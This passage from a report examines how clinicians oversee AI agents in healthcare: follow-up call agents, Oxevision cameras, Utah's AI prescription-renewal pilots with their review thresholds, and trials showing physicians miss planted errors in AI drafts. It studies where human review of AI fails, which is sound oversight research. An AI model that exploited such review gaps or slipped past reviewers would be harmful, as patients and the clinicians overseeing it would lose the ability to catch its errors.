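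Missed escalations don't have this effect, because the nurse doesn't know about them. She may even conclude that an agent that escalates so readily would never miss a sick patient. A lower threshold for escalation does catch more patients, but it helps little once the record contains the wrong answer, as it did for the floaters that Dora missed in Maastricht.

Lee and See would say that her trust needs more *functional specificity*, meaning it should follow what each part of the system can do. She has good reason to doubt any single escalation and to accept most closed calls. She also needs what they call *resolution*, the ability to tell different levels of reliability apart, but experience gives her almost no help with this. The invented agent is correct on 99.83% of the calls it closes. If it missed twice as many patients, it would still be correct on 99.66%, a difference no nurse could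 notice.

### Reliance without trust

Lee and See keep trust and reliance apart partly because workload also affects what people do.

Seven current and former nurses on Kaiser Permanente's advice lines described such pressure in The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026). They said nurses who spend more than 15 minutes on a call routinely face criticism or a performance meeting. One of them, Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, stayed on the line with a suicidal man for more than an hour until police arrived, knowing the call would raise her average call time for weeks. Kaiser denies using average call time to assess staff. The nurses spoke as their union began contract negotiations, and seven accounts cannot show how common the practice is among the 1,000 call-centre nurses the union represents.

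These nurses answer the calls themselves, but a quota would affect a nurse who takes over from an agent in much the same way. Whatever she thinks of the agent, she can finish an escalated call fastest by accepting its summary and asking nothing new. Staffing cuts have a similar effect on closed calls. If the clinic reduces its nursing hours when it introduces the agent, nobody has time to phone a patient on a hunch, and the nurses rely on the agent completely even if they would say on a questionnaire that they distrust it.

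Some tools also leave staff no way to disagree. In the union survey, 40% of nurses whose facilities use automated predictions of outcomes, complications and discharge needs said they could not change the scores to reflect their own judgement. Even where a nurse can object, doing so may take courage. Scientific American describes an emergency nurse in Nevada who refused to give rapid fluids to a woman with failing kidneys, which the charge nurse had ordered because of an AI sepsis alert. A doctor overheard the argument and gave the patient a drug instead. That nurse could point to the patient's dialysis catheter, but a nurse who suspects that the agent wrongly closed a call has only the agent's own record to argue from.

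Wells and Park (2026) make reliance imposed on nurses a central theme of *AI Comes for Nursing*, their report for the AI Now Institute. They used focus groups with nurses, industry and news sources, and a workshop to list the AI tools a nurse meets in a typical day, and then examined three: a scheduling system, the patient monitor Oxevision and Epic's charting software. The report opens with Susan, a fictional nurse whose day combines the experiences of real ones. Nobody on her ward can override the scheduling system, and an elderly patient throws a shoe at the screen of an "AI nurse" that cannot understand his accent. Wells and Park argue that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools without telling them who is responsible for an error.

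They write as critics. They call AI a "marketing term", dispute that there is a nursing shortage, and reject technical benchmarks as a sufficient test of a tool. The AI Now Institute's *Expanding our AI and healthcare portfolio* describes the institute's health research as "action-oriented". Focus groups are a good way to learn how a tool changes a shift, including changes that managers might not notice, but they cannot measure how many nurses have the same experience. Nurses with a grievance may also have been keener to take part.

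### Oxevision and the meaning of silence

Oxevision is an infrared camera system for bedrooms in psychiatric hospitals. It measures pulse and breathing without anyone entering the room, so staff do not have to wake a patient at night. *Is it safe?*, an investigation by Democracy for Sale, found that nearly half of England's mental health trusts have adopted the system and identified four deaths involving it.

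An 18-year-old woman died in Essex in July 2022 after staff reset an Oxevision alert and she went unobserved for about 50 minutes. The system raises an alert when a patient has been in the bathroom for more than three minutes, and staff must then check in person. According to Patient Safety Learning's summary, *Prevention of future deaths report* (2023), the coroner was concerned that some staff may have been using Oxevision instead of face-to-face observation. At a London hospital where a patient died in March 2023, inspectors found that staff had relied on the system while it was switched off.

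Ison Harrison's *A long wait for answers*, a law firm's account of an inquest, describes a night when staff recorded a man as asleep after he had died. Oxevision doesn't raise an alarm if a patient stops breathing. The coroner found that some staff had misunderstood what the system was for and taken too much reassurance from it.

Clinicians could misunderstand a follow-up agent in the same ways. An agent that never received Monday's surgical list makes no escalations, just as a camera that is off raises no alarms. A nurse might assume that the agent asks every patient about chest pain, as some staff wrongly believed that Oxevision would warn them about breathing. Both are mistakes about what the system is doing, and a long period without alerts will not correct them.

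Hospitals have not always kept the boundary between camera checks and staff visits simple. Oxford Health's *Oxevision camera-sensors and the care in your room* tells patients that staff may use the system to check on them without entering the bedroom. The camera therefore officially replaces some visits, and on a busy night it could easily replace others. Pennine Care's *Oxevision FAQs* present the system as an addition to current staffing levels, which at least leaves staff available to check on patients in person.

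Lionel Tarassenko, who founded Oxehealth, the company behind Oxevision, told Democracy for Sale that there is no evidence that appropriate use of the system contributed to any death. That may be true, but the inquests were largely about inappropriate use and how staff slipped into it. *‘Creepy’ Bedroom Surveillance Tech a ‘Clear Legal Risk’ for NHS Trusts* (Williamson, 2026) also reports the company's claim that Oxevision flagged 935 ligature incidents and 436 self-harm events on Essex wards. Some of those alerts may well have saved lives. But without the number of incidents that the system did not flag, the figures are like the invented clinic's 285 correct escalations with the 15 misses left out. A review commissioned by NHS England found insufficient evidence that surveillance technologies in these units achieve aims such as better safety. Eight of the nine Oxevision studies it covered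 reported conflicts of interest connected to the company.

### Staff who feel relieved

Many clinicians like these tools. Oxehealth quotes ward staff who say that Oxevision has eased their stress and given them time for meaningful conversations with patients. The company chose the quotations, but there is no reason to doubt that the relief is real. In McKinsey's *Nurses share promise and pitfalls of AI*, between 63% and 70% of nurses rated each of eight AI applications "very helpful". The lowest figure, 63%, was for summarising notes and records, though 41% of nurses said they were not at all familiar with that application. Unless McKinsey asked only nurses who knew the tool how helpful it was, some of them were rating what they hoped it would do.

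Staff also seem to trust a tool more when a colleague helped introduce it. A wound-care nurse at Mount Sinai proposed a system that predicts bedsores and now trains her colleagues to use it. Robbie Freeman, a former bedside nurse who runs the hospital's digital work, told Scientific American that her role partly explains the system's high adoption. Staff at the same hospital disagree about Sofiya, the agent that phones patients. The director of the unit that uses it credits it with saving nursing time, while Denash Forbes, a nurse there for 37 years, testified to New York's City Council that nurses must still check its work.

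Relief is hard to interpret, because a monitor that misses problems without anyone noticing is as reassuring as one that works. The Oxevision users who felt reassured may have felt much the same as the staff whom the coroner thought too reassured.

Few, if any, published studies have interviewed the nurses and doctors who rely on automated follow-up calls. Research on these calls has focused on patients and accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted System in Postoperative Follow-up of Orthopedic Patients*, for instance, compares 270 patients in Beijing who were phoned by an automated system after surgery with 2,656 who were phoned by staff. Most evidence on staff attitudes therefore comes from studies of bedside alerts and monitors, where a clinician can walk over and look at the patient. Trust in an agent that phones people at home may well develop differently.

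### Moving trust towards calibration

A clinic can show staff the agent's misses, tell them which patients it works badly for, and report what happened to patients after closed calls. No published trials seem to have tested any of these measures among staff who supervise follow-up agents, so the case for them rests on older research and some arithmetic.

Sharing misses takes little extra work. If the invented clinic traces three a year and describes each one to all ten nurses, every nurse hears of three instead of an average of 0.3. Some evidence suggests that such second-hand information changes behaviour. Lee and See cite an experiment in which false alarms made people respond more slowly to warnings, but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted the effect. Because even inaccurate information can change how people respond, a clinic has good reason to give staff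 figures from its own tests before they hear the vendor's.

A nurse can act on limits that are stated for each patient group. Suppose that 2,000 of the invented clinic's 10,000 calls go to people with heart failure, that 100 of these patients need a clinician, and that the agent misses ten of the 100. It then misses only five of the other 200 patients who need one. If it makes false escalations at the same rate in both groups, about one closed call in 172 is a miss among the heart failure patients, against one in 1,405 among everyone else. The overall figure of one in 583 describes neither group, and a nurse who knows the separate figures can spend her spare hour phoning people with heart failure. The support for stating limits this way is mainly theoretical. Lee and See argue that specific trust is more likely to match what a system can do, but they warn that information alone won't produce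 appropriate trust, because people base trust on feelings and rules of thumb as well as analysis. An instruction to phone the heart failure patients may therefore work better than a table of sensitivities.

Outcomes are the hardest to supply because someone has to look for emergency visits and readmissions after a closed call and send the nurse the result. Lee and See describe trust as an attitude that depends on the history of what a system has done, so a fuller history should improve it. But clinicians could also overreact to what they learn. One recording of a dying man telling the agent that he feels "not too bad" might lead a whole team to go back to phoning every patient. Lee and See report that trust with a single basis can be volatile, which is a reason to present such a case with the number of calls the agent closed correctly and an explanation of what went wrong.

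Handing the task back to people now and then has firmer support. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats it as an established finding that intermittently returning control to the operator can prevent complacency. A clinic could have its nurses make one day's follow-up calls each month. At one miss in 583 closed calls, they would seldom find an error by the agent, so the benefit would be to keep them attentive and remind them how patients describe symptoms.

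All of this depends on staff being willing to report what they find. *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* (Diaz, 2026) covers a survey in which 65% of hospital nursing professionals reported behavioural tracking. If a clinic responds to a missed escalation by asking which nurse should have listened to the call, staff will probably report fewer missed escalations.

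## Deciding what clinicians review and when to stop

Before a clinic starts using an agent, it has to decide which of the agent's outputs a clinician will review, when, and what evidence would justify reviewing fewer.

Reviewing everything beforehand suits work that can wait, such as drafted messages and prescription renewals. In a chat, where the patient expects an immediate answer, a clinician can check each reply shortly after it is sent. The French health insurer Alan supervises its medical chat assistant, Mo, this way. A clinician can also follow the conversation live and step in. Google chose live supervision for its 2026 clinic study of AMIE, a conversational medical AI, and the ophthalmologists in the English Dora study also supervised live, listening to each call. In routine use, clinicians usually review only the cases the agent escalates, though the clinic may later review a sample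 of the closed calls.

The time required differs widely. Suppose a nurse at the invented clinic can read the agent's report of an eight-minute call in one minute. The hours below exclude time spent phoning the escalated patients.

| Arrangement | When a clinician looks | Can she stop an error before it reaches the patient? | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior review of every report | Before the decision takes effect | Yes | 167 |
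| Rapid review of every report | Soon after the patient hears it | No, but she can correct it quickly | 167 |
| Live supervision of every call | During the call | Yes | 1,333 |
| Hand-off on escalation only | After an escalation | Not on closed calls | 0 |
| Listening to 10% of closed calls | Days or weeks later | No | 117 |

Reading a report takes little time, partly because the report leaves out much of the call. A report that lists "no floaters" doesn't show that the patient first said she had them, as happened in Maastricht. A reviewer would have to listen to the call to find that out.

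A clinic can also change arrangements as evidence builds up. Utah has written schedules for such changes into public contracts with several companies, so outsiders can examine them in detail.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Doctronic, an American company with an AI health assistant, began renewing prescriptions in Utah in January 2026. The patient proves her identity, sends a photograph of the pill bottle or label, and answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in her health. The AI also checks Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. It then approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or sends the request to a physician. It is not allowed to change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

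Technically, state and federal laws do not allow AI to handle prescriptions. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived the requirements and that the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets the terms. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the AI sends renewals directly and physicians review every one afterwards. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month. An approved renewal outside that sample is much like a closed call, except that a pharmacist still handles it and can refer it to a physician.

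Published accounts differ on whether 250 means patients or cases in each drug class. The signed agreement sets the number at 250 patients across all drugs, but the state has since changed the rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot used to advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Each medication group now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. Even for the old rule, the office counts prescriptions where the agreement counts patients, and the totals differ because many patients renew more than one medicine. Doctronic's co-chief executive Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that many come back almost immediately to renew a second or third.

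Counting by group is a clear improvement over counting in total, because Doctronic's list contains about 190 drugs and 250 prescriptions in total would average little more than one per drug. The list sorts the drugs into at least nine classes, including eye medicines and anticoagulants (blood thinners). If those classes are the groups, physicians will review at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance.

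Fierce Healthcare describes the phase after that as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires physicians to review all of them. For 1,000 renewals, a 10% check would leave 900 that no physician reviewed.

### The board's objection and the first results

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors, learned of the agreement only after it had taken effect. On 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that renewing a prescription requires a new clinical decision about the dose, side effects and interactions.

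The state refused a day later. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), two officials replied that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. This is a good reason not to suspend prior review, but it has little bearing on what happens once that review stops, when the board's concern matters most.

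In May the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests and escalated the other 28%. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The physicians judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious.

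A second physician then reviewed the disputed renewals and usually agreed with the AI's recommendation. At least one physician found renewal appropriate in 97% of the recommended renewals. But only the disputed cases got a second review, so it could raise this figure but not lower it. If a second physician had also checked the 91% that the first approved, they would probably have disputed some of them.

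The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. Much of the 9% may therefore reflect ordinary differences between doctors. But in 3% of the recommended renewals, or 300 in every 10,000, neither physician was satisfied with the information. Most of these patients would probably come to no harm, and the state's analysis rated the risk in disputed cases as generally mild. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. It also stated that outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found potential vulnerabilities.

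Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* summarises a commentary by Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law, who noted that there were no plans for an independent evaluation. The state has since started one and set up a working group with the licensing board. In August the pilot was still under prior review. Its first term ended in October 2026, and the state can grant up to two 12-month extensions.

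### Agreement with someone who has seen the answer

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, wrote to the licensing board in June that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe to use independently. It wanted to know whether the AI misses clinically significant problems. Having a physician review renewals the AI has already recommended is a weak test of this.

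Suppose an AI recommends 1,000 renewals, 30 of which a careful physician would refuse. A physician who decides on each request before seeing the AI's answer refuses all 30, so the agreement rate is 97%. Another physician sees the recommendation first and catches only 15 of the 30, so her agreement rate is 98.5%. A third is in a hurry and approves everything, so the agreement rate is 100%. The AI is equally good in all three cases, but agreement rises as the review gets less careful. A company or regulator that uses agreement to decide when to end review could therefore end it because the reviewers have stopped paying attention.

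The physician also depends on the AI for her information. Utah's 91% means that physicians found renewal appropriate based on what the AI had gathered. If the AI's information omitted a patient's failing kidneys, the physician probably didn't know about them either, and would agree with the AI. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) acknowledges that Surescripts does not reliably show recent laboratory values or a new diagnosis such as bipolar disorder, and that this information matters most in the care of chronic disease, which the pilot covers.

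The office nevertheless recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full medical record or have a free video appointment, without requiring either. It reasoned that the drug list already excludes the drugs for which a full record matters most, and that doctors in ordinary practice often approve renewals from a queue without looking closely at recent tests. It also expected the pilot's data to be worth the remaining risk. The office noted that about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a strict requirement could shut out patients who have the most to gain.

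The comparison with ordinary practice is fair, but the memorandum is less convincing on the choice of drugs. It says the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but it proposes a blood test within 30 days of the first refill for chlorthalidone, a diuretic on the list. It also calls for current laboratory results to be on file before Doctronic renews certain anticoagulants.

Independent agreement is harder to obtain but worth the effort for at least some cases. To get it, a physician would open the patient's full record, ask her own questions and write down a decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. The clinicians in Maastricht came close to this in week 1, when they phoned patients themselves. A clinic could ask clinicians to do this for a random tenth of cases during prior review, when they already spend time on every case.

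### What the thresholds can show

Even if reviewers catch every error, finding none in a sample doesn't show that the error rate is zero. If each case has a probability *p* of containing an error, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is roughly 3 divided by *n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. With no errors in 250 cases, the true rate could still be about 1.2%, and with none in 1,000, it could be about 0.3%. The rule is slightly more lenient than the exact interval for Dora's sensitivity because that interval leaves a 2.5% chance at each end.

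The invented clinic's agent misses 15 patients in 10,000 calls. It has a 69% chance of completing 250 calls without a miss, and an agent that misses twice as many patients has a 47% chance, so a test of that length does little to tell them apart. Over 1,000 calls, the chances fall to 22% and 5%, which makes the longer test much more informative. These figures assume that a reviewer recognises every miss.

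Utah has used different thresholds for different companies. Legion Health renews psychiatric medicines, such as common antidepressants, for patients who already take them. Nolla Health's pilot, announced in October 2026, goes further because its AI diagnoses acne and issues the first prescription. Adult patients fill in a questionnaire and use a phone to scan their faces from five angles. The AI can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin cream. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists Legion's thresholds, and ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives Nolla's.

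| Pilot | Reviewed beforehand | Reviewed afterwards | Last stage | Required agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, as signed | 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% each month | No number in the agreement |
| Legion | 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random sample each month | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla | 100 patients, by two physicians | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly | 10% each month | 95% |

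Doctronic's 91% would fail both of the other companies' tests, while its 97% would pass Nolla's but not Legion's. The agreement with Doctronic requires the company to report how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no minimum. The state can still hold the company back because it must approve each move to a new phase. But a minimum set in advance is harder to dispute after a year of work, when everyone involved would like to proceed.

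Legion's first threshold allows at most four disagreements between physicians and the AI in 250 requests. This is less strict than it looks, because an AI that physicians would disagree with on 3% of requests in the long run would still pass about one time in eight. After exactly four disagreements, the true rate could be as high as 3.6%. The threshold for the next 1,000 requests allows up to nine disagreements, which is compatible with a true rate of about 1.6%.

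Nolla's thresholds are looser. Five disagreements among 100 patients would satisfy the 95% rule, although the true disagreement rate could then be about 10%. Nolla must also have no serious adverse events before it advances, but the true rate could still be as high as 3% if there are none in 100 patients, or 0.6% if there are none in 500. Two physicians must independently approve each of the first prescriptions. This should catch more mistakes than one physician would, but both are judging a prescription that the AI has already written.

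The state also sets a more useful condition: the AI must not miss any "hard stops", which are reasons to refuse or escalate, such as pregnancy. Only patients with such a reason count in that test. If ten of the first 100 patients have one and the AI catches all ten, it could still miss about 26% of such patients in the long run. (The rule of three gives 30%, which is too high for so few cases.) Staff can add seeded test cases, for example by having someone pose as a pregnant patient and ask for tretinoin.

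The same arithmetic supports Utah's switch to separate counts for each medication group. Under the old rule, a group that made up a tenth of renewals would have had about 25 of the 250 cases. If those 25 had no errors, the group's true error rate could still be about 12%.

The rate needs to be lower where a mistake can do more harm. A wrong acne cream usually means irritated skin and a few wasted weeks, but a wrongly renewed anticoagulant can cause a fatal bleed. Doctronic's list includes the anticoagulants apixaban and rivaroxaban. The May memorandum proposes that the AI ask about bleeding, recent declines in neurological function and planned procedures before each refill of these drugs, and that any positive answer go to a physician. It also calls for a physician visit at about day 90. The equivalent for a follow-up clinic would be to keep reviewing calls to heart failure patients long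 after it has stopped reviewing calls about cataracts.

### When full review should come back

A clinic that has reduced review needs to know in advance what would make it resume it. Utah's rules for pilots such as Nolla's, for example, require the company to report any severe adverse event, critical system failure or data breach within 24 hours. The company must then stop issuing prescriptions by AI alone and return to physician review of every case. Utah's agreement with Doctronic lets the state end that pilot at any time and for any reason.

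Software updates are easier to overlook because nothing has gone wrong. Doctronic's agreement describes updating the AI regularly and using feedback from clinical outcomes to train it. After the first results, co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, given that physicians had found 31% of escalations overcautious. The state, by contrast, called overcaution in a new system "appropriate and welcome". At the invented clinic, a similar adjustment halved the false escalations but doubled the missed ones. Physicians who reviewed 250 cases before such a change tested the earlier version, so the count should start again.

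A new language model, a new speech recogniser or a different threshold for escalation justifies a return to prior review or live supervision, because each can change which patients the agent misses. The clinic's contract should require the vendor to announce such changes, since staff may not notice them otherwise. If the vendor changes only the wording of the greeting, it is enough to run some stored calls through the new version and compare the decisions.

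Mello warns about "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny the tool first received. Extending a tool to new kinds of patients is a common form of it. When a clinic has tested an agent on English-speaking cataract patients and then extends it to Turkish speakers or people with heart failure, it should restore full review for the new group only. Utah's system of medication groups works similarly.

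A serious miss is harder to turn into a rule. The invented clinic's agent misses a patient about every three and a half weeks even when it works as well as it did in testing, so a clinic that returned to full review after every miss it discovered might never stop full review. A better trigger is a miss that caused or could have caused severe harm, or several misses with the same cause. For example, if a patient with a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) told the agent that he was "a bit puffed" and the agent recorded no breathlessness, nurses should review every call about breathing until the vendor has fixed the problem. They should also search earlier closed calls for patients who used similar words, since some may still need help.

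All of this requires staff. Listening to every closed call at the invented clinic would take about 22 hours a week. If managers have already given those hours to another department, the clinic can't carry out its plan to restore full review. The clinic could instead agree to suspend the agent and go back to phoning patients, but that would take even more staff.

### Liability once no clinician reviews

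Under its agreement with Doctronic, Utah will not take action against the company for letting its AI authorise prescription renewals, so long as the company keeps to the terms. The state also will not discipline a physician whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber and who has no direct contact with the patient. Patients can still sue.

According to the state's FAQ, every prescription carries a licensed physician's name, and the licensing standards for responsible professionals remain "untouched". This is hard to reconcile with the waiver in the signed agreement. A physician can be the prescriber of record for thousands of renewals she has never seen, and the state has promised not to discipline her for that alone.

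Patients' right to sue initially looked weaker in practice. Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for medical malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The May memorandum proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims about renewals. The state's current rules prohibit companies in the pilots from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm and require them to carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or self-insure.

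If an unreviewed renewal injures a patient, Doctronic is the most obvious defendant, and the named physician might be another. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Mello says courts haven't worked out how to divide the blame, mostly because nobody has asked them to yet. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI, which could help an injured patient collect damages but doesn't settle who was at fault.

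The waiver applies only to the companies and tasks that Utah has approved, so it doesn't protect a hospital that runs its own follow-up agent, or that hospital's nurses. Before review stops, the hospital should agree in writing with its vendor and insurer on who pays for a missed escalation and which clinician, if any, is responsible for a closed call. If the software enters a nurse's name on calls she never heard, she should know about it and be able to refuse.

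## Why clinicians who review the agent's work miss its errors

Prior review protects patients only if the reviewer notices when the agent is wrong. Agreement rates such as Utah's 91% don't show how many errors reviewers let through, but researchers can measure this by planting errors and counting the ones that reviewers miss.

### Four faulty drafts

*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro et al., 2025) examined how physicians review AI-drafted replies to patients. According to PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area each read 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. They could edit each draft before "sending" it. Four drafts contained errors.

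Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four drafts. One had a typo in the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave generic advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

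Fifteen of the 20 physicians missed the ketoacidosis, and at least 13 missed each of the other three errors. The physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, so the counts for those three can't be much higher than 13. One physician caught all four errors.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent each faulty draft unchanged, and at least four others edited the text but left the error in. A clinic that treats edits as a sign of careful review would have been reassured by those edits.

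Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% said the drafts were safe to use, but they could hardly have accounted for errors they hadn't noticed. When a clinic asks its staff whether an agent is safe, their answers will likewise leave out the errors they missed.

The study had only 20 physicians, so the true detection rate for the ketoacidosis draft could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. It was also a simulation, and physicians may take less care when no child is actually ill, or more care when researchers are watching. Its biggest gap is the lack of a group that answered the messages without AI. Some of these physicians might have mistaken the ketoacidosis for a stomach bug on their own, although they would probably not have misspelled the medicine in the same way.

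Physicians in real clinics have been less willing to accept drafts as written. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which only 2.6% of drafts were sent with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also reports that clinicians in live pilots used few drafts and edited nearly all of those. The drafts in those pilots may have been too poor for clinicians to rely on. If so, Biro's simulation may become a better guide to practice as drafts improve.

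### Trials of wrong advice

In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested the effect of bad advice in a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

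Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with errors planted in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the adjusted difference in those cases was about 28 points. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases among physicians given error-free advice and 76.1% among those given flawed advice.

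Both groups had access to ChatGPT, so that loss may partly reflect help that the second group never received. A study of 223 healthcare professionals did include a baseline. Wrong AI recommendations pushed their accuracy well below it, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) also compared physicians with and without AI. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant followed a random selection of these conversations and suggested diagnoses. The doctors named the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of the others.

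When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time among doctors who saw the suggestion and 38.8% of the time among doctors who didn't. The difference could be due to chance (odds ratio 2.1, 95% confidence interval 0.9 to 5.2). The cases were deliberately difficult, so the same symptoms probably misled both the doctors and the AI. Some of the misses in Biro's study may have the same explanation, in which case removing the AI would not have prevented them.

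### When review makes the output worse

A reviewer can also make a correct answer wrong. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested g-AMIE, a version of Google's AMIE that questions patients by text but is not allowed to give a diagnosis or personal medical advice. After the conversation, it writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient. A physician reads both alongside the full transcript, edits them, and then sends the message or asks for another consultation.

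Actors played patients in 60 scenarios, repeating each one with g-AMIE, with an early-career physician, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The same restriction on advice applied to all three. Twenty experienced physicians reviewed and edited the notes without knowing who had written them. Other physicians then rated both the original and edited versions.

The reviewers consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up, and they improved its recommendations for follow-up. But their edits made its diagnoses worse in 21.7% of scenarios (13 of 60) and better in only 6.7% (4). The edits also tended to make its choice of tests worse. In 43.3% of scenarios, the raters judged that the reviewer had not edited the patient message appropriately.

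Edits to the human clinicians' notes generally helped, improving the diagnoses in 20% of scenarios for the early-career physicians and about 17% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that part of the contrast with edits to g-AMIE's notes may be regression towards the mean, since g-AMIE's diagnoses were better to begin with and had more room to get worse. The reviewers had no special training for the task, and they may have imagined a different clinic than the raters did.

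Reviewing g-AMIE's work took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. It took slightly longer than reviewing the human clinicians' notes, probably because g-AMIE wrote more. In interviews, reviewers said the editing was mentally demanding.

These results are weak grounds for dropping review. A rare error that could kill someone barely changes an average rating of diagnoses, and removing one invented symptom may do more good than several slightly worse lists of diagnoses do harm. The results do suggest that reviewers should have a reason for changing a diagnosis, and that a clinic should check what effect its reviewers' edits have.

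### How errors get past a careful reader

*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A physician who starts from a finished draft will often adjust its wording without working through the case again. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists viewed and rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

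Fluent writing probably makes anchoring worse, because readers tend to take good prose as a sign of good thinking. Sarah Preum, who worked on a Dartmouth analysis of patient messages, said in Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) that AI can "sound like a doctor but not think like one". Hu and colleagues also describe a study of cancer messages in which physicians' replies became more consistent when they started from AI drafts. That consistency is welcome if the draft is good, but about 7% of the drafts in the study posed a risk of severe harm or death.

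Omissions are harder to notice than false statements because nothing on the page looks wrong. A reviewer can check a dose against the chart, but she had to think of ketoacidosis herself to notice what the reply about stomach viruses left out. Physicians missed this omission more often than any other error, but only by about two people out of 20, and most of them also missed the typo. Four drafts are too few to show how much harder omissions are to notice. The g-AMIE study fits the idea somewhat better, since reviewers reliably removed invented details but often failed to make the message appropriate.

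Errors are also harder to find when they are rare. In visual search experiments, people miss a larger share of targets when few images contain one. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. Unlike complacency, it can affect people who are looking hard and have no machine to trust. Biro and colleagues suspected a related effect in their study, that reviewers became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. But they didn't vary the number of faulty drafts, so their study can't show whether rarity was the cause.

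A follow-up clinic would meet far fewer errors than the physicians in these experiments did.

| Outputs under review | Share with an error |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT's flawed advice in Pakistan | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Mammogram suggestions after the first ten | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Biro's drafted replies | 4 of 18 (22%) |
| Closed calls at the invented clinic | 15 of 8,745 (0.17%) |

Suppose a nurse at the invented clinic reads the report of every closed call and catches five of the 15 missed escalations, or a third, which is the share of faulty drafts that Biro's physicians caught. She also phones 2% of the healthy patients because something in their reports looks odd, which adds about 175 unnecessary calls. She will reasonably start to ignore small oddities to save time, but she could then miss one of the five if his report contained only a small oddity.

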